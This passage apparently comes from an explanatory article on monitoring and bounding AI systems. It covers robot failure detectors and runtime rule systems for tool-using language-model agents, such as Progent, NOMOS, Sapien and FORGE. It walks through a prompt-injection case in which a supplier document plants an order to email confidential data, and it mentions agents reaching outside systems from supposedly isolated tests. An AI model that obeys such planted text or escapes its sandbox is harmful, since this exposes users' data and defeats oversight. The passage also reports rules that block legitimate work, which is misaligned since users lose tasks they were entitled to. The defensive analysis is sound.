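*Physical AI* distinguishes between getting out of immediate danger, restoring the conditions needed for the task, and continuing the task. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the next, so developers have to measure them separately. *RoboMonitor* (2026) reports detection and recovery separately for a real robot that packed reels. In 40 trials, 18 failures occurred. The monitor detected 15 of them (83%), and the robot recovered from 13 of those 15, or 72% of all failures. It completed 35 trials.

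An alarm can also make things worse by interrupting an attempt that would have succeeded. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured this with simulated robot arms that followed written instructions. They saved the simulation every few steps, then restarted it from each saved point to compare the outcomes of different responses. They ran 128,340 of these continuations.

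One policy failed in 66 of 481 attempts. Only 14 of those failures were recoverable by carrying on, meaning that there was a saved point from which continuing had at least an estimated 50% chance of success. The researchers then added a scripted manoeuvre in which the arm froze, put down anything it was holding, pulled back and started again. With either response available, 34 of the failures were recoverable. But when the researchers weakened the policy by adding noise to its movements, 51 of 87 failures were recoverable by carrying on and only 41 with the manoeuvre. Whether a state is recoverable therefore depends partly on the fallback.

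They also calculated how many false alarms a robot can afford if it responds to each alarm by stopping and starting the task again. They set the cost of a reset at 1 and the running time of a typical successful attempt at 0.1. Stopping a doomed attempt immediately then saves about 0.23, because it would otherwise run until the time limit. Interrupting a good attempt costs about 1.24, mostly for the reset and the new attempt. With a failure rate $p$ of 13.7%, the two balance when the share of good attempts interrupted is

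$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{0.23}{1.24} \approx 0.159 \times 0.185 \approx 2.9\%$$

This assumes a detector that recognizes every failure at the start. One of the real monitors detected 88% of failures, on average 133 steps into a 220-step attempt, which lowered the break-even rate to 1%. It interrupted 7.25% of good attempts, so ignoring it would have resulted in a lower cost. The monitors passed 61 of 75 comparisons based on the accuracy and timing of their alarms, but none of 15 cost comparisons showed that acting on the alarms was clearly better than never intervening. With the same alarms, using the scripted manoeuvre instead of a reset reduced the extra cost to a third or less.

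These figures measure only time, because every failure in the simulations was a timeout. If each failure also did damage equivalent to ten resets, and stopping immediately prevented that damage, the break-even rate for the perfect detector would rise from 2.9% to about 57%. A monitor that wastes time on a packing line could therefore be well worth having on a robot that works beside people, provided its fallback prevents the harm.

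## Can the actions of software agents be bounded?

A software agent is often easier to stop than a robot, because the computer can block an action. If the agent tries to pay the wrong person, no money moves, and the agent gets an error message and can try something else. With software, the harder problem is working out which actions the agent can take.

Most such agents now use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which developers train partly by reinforcement learning. The model acts by writing calls to tools, which are functions that read a file, send an email or run a program. Each call names the tool and gives its arguments, such as the recipient of an email. Ordinary software carries out the call and returns the result, and the model then writes its next call.

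*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) defines a software agent in much the same terms as an MDP, with states, actions, observations and a policy. In that definition, the state is the model's representation of the situation. A safety bound needs a broader state that includes every system the tools can affect, such as the user's files, inbox and bank account. The action set consists of the tools and the permissions they run under.

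### Three narrow tools or one broad one

Suppose a company gives an agent three tools for handling 20 invoices. One reads an invoice, one pays it in full to the supplier on file, and one sets a reminder about it for any of the next 30 days. The software rejects invalid arguments and never pays an invoice twice. The agent then has $20 + 20 + 20 \times 30 = 640$ possible actions. An engineer could list them all, and the most the agent can spend is the total of the 20 invoices.

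Now suppose the company replaces all three with a single tool that runs any Python program the agent writes. The list of tools is shorter, but a single call can now read and change files, start other programs and open network connections, in any combination that the program's permissions allow. This range of effects is a bigger problem than the number of possible inputs. There are about $10^{198}$ ways to fill just 100 characters, though most of these aren't working programs. An email tool also accepts endless different texts, but each call only delivers text to a recipient.

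No algorithm can work out what every possible program will do, so checking a program before it runs is not always enough. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a tool for sending money, whose effect is clear from the recipient and the amount, with a tool for running Python, whose effect depends on the program it is given. A rule can look for a known command that deletes files, but a programmer can write the same deletion in many other ways. In one of their two benchmarks, Tiffany and colleagues removed the general Python tool and required specific rules for terminal commands.

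The bound therefore has to be in the permissions and interfaces, because a Python tool renamed "calculator" could still run the same programs. Suppose the operating system runs the agent's code under an account that can read one folder, write to another and open no network connections. If the operating system enforces those limits, no program the agent writes can send the invoices to anyone outside. This holds however the agent behaves, as with the drone's reachable set. A separate service can hold the payment password and accept only the checked invoice calls.

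Even a tool that seems only to read can have side effects. Fetching a web page, for example, sends the site's owner an address that can contain private information. In one of its tests, *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) therefore applies the same rule to fetching pages as to posting on them.

This kind of bound also depends on knowing every connection the agent has. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) note in *Progent* that one version of their software, which checks calls on their way to outside tools, can't protect tools built into the agent that bypass it. Tiffany and colleagues mention that agents have already attacked outside infrastructure. In 2026, some agents reached outside systems from tests that were supposed to be isolated, which shows that the environment assumed for those tests left out real connections.

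### Ordinary calls in a harmful order

Agents that read emails and web pages are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the text and the model follows them. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the resulting tool calls can be harmful as a sequence even if each call is ordinary. Even the 640 invoice actions allow about $10^{28}$ sequences of ten, too many for an engineer to review one by one.

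Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, deal with this by writing rules about an action's history. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarize a supplier's document, which contains a planted instruction to send internal data to a stranger. The agent reads the document, reads a confidential file and tries to send an email. Each step could be legitimate. Their system, FORGE, blocks the email with one rule in Datalog, a language for querying databases, which in ordinary logical notation is

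$$\text{ExternalSend}(a) \wedge \text{Tainted}(a) \wedge \text{HasSecret}(a) \;\to\; \text{Deny}(a)$$

An action is "tainted" if untrusted text may have influenced it, directly or through earlier steps. The software tracks secrets in the same way. The rule works even if nobody recognizes the attack. But the software can't determine which text influenced the model, so it treats everything the agent has observed as an influence. Once the agent has read both files, the rule blocks every email to an outsider, even harmless ones.

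### Five ways to write the rules

An AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In the main example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a family member, and the response is to ask the user. Other responses include stopping or taking a predefined action instead. AgentSpec allows any action that no rule covers.

Progent does the reverse and blocks any call that no rule allows. Its rules set conditions on a tool's arguments, for example that a message may go only to Alice. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that the current rules allow and $A(P')$ the set under the proposed rules, a solver checks whether

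$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

A change that only removes permissions from the agent takes effect automatically. Any other change needs the user's approval, as 6% of changes did in one benchmark. A planted instruction therefore can't add a permission without the user's approval, but a careless user can still approve it.

NOMOS uses a language model to match each sentence of a company's written policy to a fixed list of conditions that software can evaluate, such as whether a ticket is basic economy. Before each call, the software checks the rules using only tool results and the user's messages, so the agent can't get a payment through by claiming the user approved it.

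Yu and colleagues found that such automatically written rules are often faulty. "Authenticate the user first" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication. Simple checks repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline because of structural errors like this one. Another rule was structurally valid but had the wrong meaning. The policy required checking that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the rule forbade requesting payment while a bill was overdue. The team caught the error by replaying old conversations, in which the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests from successful runs.

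The closest relative of the shields used in reinforcement learning comes from Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*. They translate a procedural manual into temporal logic and then into a game between the agent and its environment, like the drone's game against the wind. For example, a travel manual may require the agent to check the distance before it books anything:

$$\neg\,\text{booked} \;\;\mathsf{W}\;\; \text{distance checked}$$

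The symbol $\mathsf{W}$ means that the left side must hold until the right side happens, or forever if it never does. MENTOR blocks any call after which the agent could no longer comply, and suggests a permitted next step. The suggestions matter because agents under other systems often kept repeating a blocked call.

Sapien's rules describe whole sequences of calls. For the request "refund the person who sent me money last week", the agent must first list the transactions and may then send money only to a sender on that list, in the amount received. A language model writes the rule before the agent reads anything from outside, so planted text can't influence the rule. But if the user asks the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list, part of the rule can't be written until the agent has read the list. An attacker who can edit the list can then change the rule.

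### Fewer attacks, and sometimes fewer finished tasks

Several of these systems were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted instructions. Toolathlon has longer tasks and over 600 tools. In the table, "unsafe outcomes" are successful attacks, except for AgentSpec, where they are hazardous household instructions that a simulated robot carried out. The completion rates are for safe tasks or runs without an attack.

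| System | Test | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Household robot | From 0–79%, depending on the hazard, to 0% | 58.6% → 54.3% |
| Progent | AgentDojo | 39.9% → 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% |
| NOMOS | AgentDojo, banking | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| NOMOS | AgentDojo, Slack messaging | 70.5% → 0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |
| Sapien | AgentDojo, attacker controls the agent | 100% → 5–7% | 1 to 5 fewer of 97 |
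| Sapien | Part of Toolathlon, attacker controls the agent | 100% → 15–38% | 45 → 43 of 80 |

The systems can't be ranked from these results, because the models and attacks differ. Sapien's figures look worst partly because its test is the strictest. Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent, and asked whether any allowed sequence of calls would achieve the attacker's goal, which is close to computing a reachable set. If the rules forbid a tool that the attack needs, the answer is certainly no. In other cases, they relied on replays of known attacks, another agent's search for a successful attack, and their own judgement.

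On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks, a plain list of permitted tools stopped only 23–35% of attacks, compared with 63–85% for Sapien, because the attacks used tools that the user's task also needed. But tasks took longer with Sapien, averaging 679 seconds on the full benchmark, compared with 548 without any rules.

The Slack result shows how much useful work a strict bound can prevent. NOMOS allowed the agent to write only to people and channels the user had named. But a normal request, such as summarizing an article that Bob posted, can require following a link the user never mentioned. An attack also gets the agent to act on something it found while reading, so the rule stopped both. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) found a similar trade-off. With its policy, an agent resisted all 735 attacks but completed 351 of the tasks, while without the policy it resisted 425 attacks and completed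 523 tasks.

Yu and colleagues also ran Progent on the banking tasks, using a smaller model to write its rules. Attacks still succeeded 5.6% of the time, and completed tasks fell from 79.2% to 62.5%. Most of the successful attacks occurred in two tasks where the user asked to pay a bill but didn't name the recipient's account, so rules based on the request had no account to check against. Yu and colleagues are a rival team, but the explanation is convincing. NOMOS stopped those attacks, but in one of the two tasks it also refused the legitimate payment, because the correct account number appeared only in the bill.

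Rules can also help an agent finish its work when following the procedure is part of the task. In a simulated airline service desk, NOMOS reduced the booking changes that broke policy from 234 of 353 to 3 of 116, and raised the share of tasks the agent completed in all five attempts from 20% to 32%. On a related set of airline tasks, MENTOR raised the share that GPT-5.4 mini completed correctly in all five attempts from 34% to 61%.

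Results for agents that write code are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent risky instructions and reported that AgentSpec caught over 90% of unsafe programs. Overall, it flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run. In two categories it flagged none of 58 programs, but inspection showed that these didn't contain the intended flaws. Without those categories, it flagged 91%. The researchers then judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run. They had written the rules from descriptions of the risks being tested, so the rules might miss more unsafe programs in ordinary use. The test also didn't measure how many useful programs the rules would block.

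### Payment limits and misleading messages

Some rules need only a comparison of numbers or names. "No payment above $100" is one:

$$\Box\,(\text{pay} \to \text{amount} \le 100)$$

An agent could still make ten payments of $100, so the company may also want a daily limit, which requires adding the day's spending to the state:

$$\Box\,(\text{pay} \to \text{spent today} + \text{amount} \le 500)$$

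Software can likewise check that a file is in a permitted folder, that a booking has at most five passengers, or that the user approved a change before the agent made it.

No such formula exists for "never send a misleading message". A message can mislead even if every sentence is true, depending on what the reader already knows. Progent, NOMOS and MENTOR check tool calls and don't judge whether the text an agent writes is true or fair. Sapien can ask a second language model a narrow question, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document. This is a sensible addition because the second model can block calls but can't allow any that the exact rules forbid. But planted text could fool it too, so Tiffany and colleagues assumed in their security test that it approved every call. About 82% of the AgentDojo attacks that got past Sapien depended on meaning in this way.

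Designers can replace the vague rule with a stricter, exact one. If an agent is allowed to send customers only the sentence "Your refund of [amount] will arrive by [date]", software can check both values against the company's records. This works for refund notices, but an agent that negotiates with suppliers needs to write freely, so a person may have to read its messages before they go out.

Exact rules can also allow harm that their writers didn't consider. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule system, warns that rules can give consistent answers without being correct or complete. In one NOMOS test, the policy let an agent email the user's passport and credit-card numbers to an address that the user had named for another purpose. In 8 of 288 banking runs, the policy let an agent make a payment that the attacker had requested, to someone already in the account's history. Giving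 the agent a separate account with $500 and no overdraft would limit the loss, whoever received the money.
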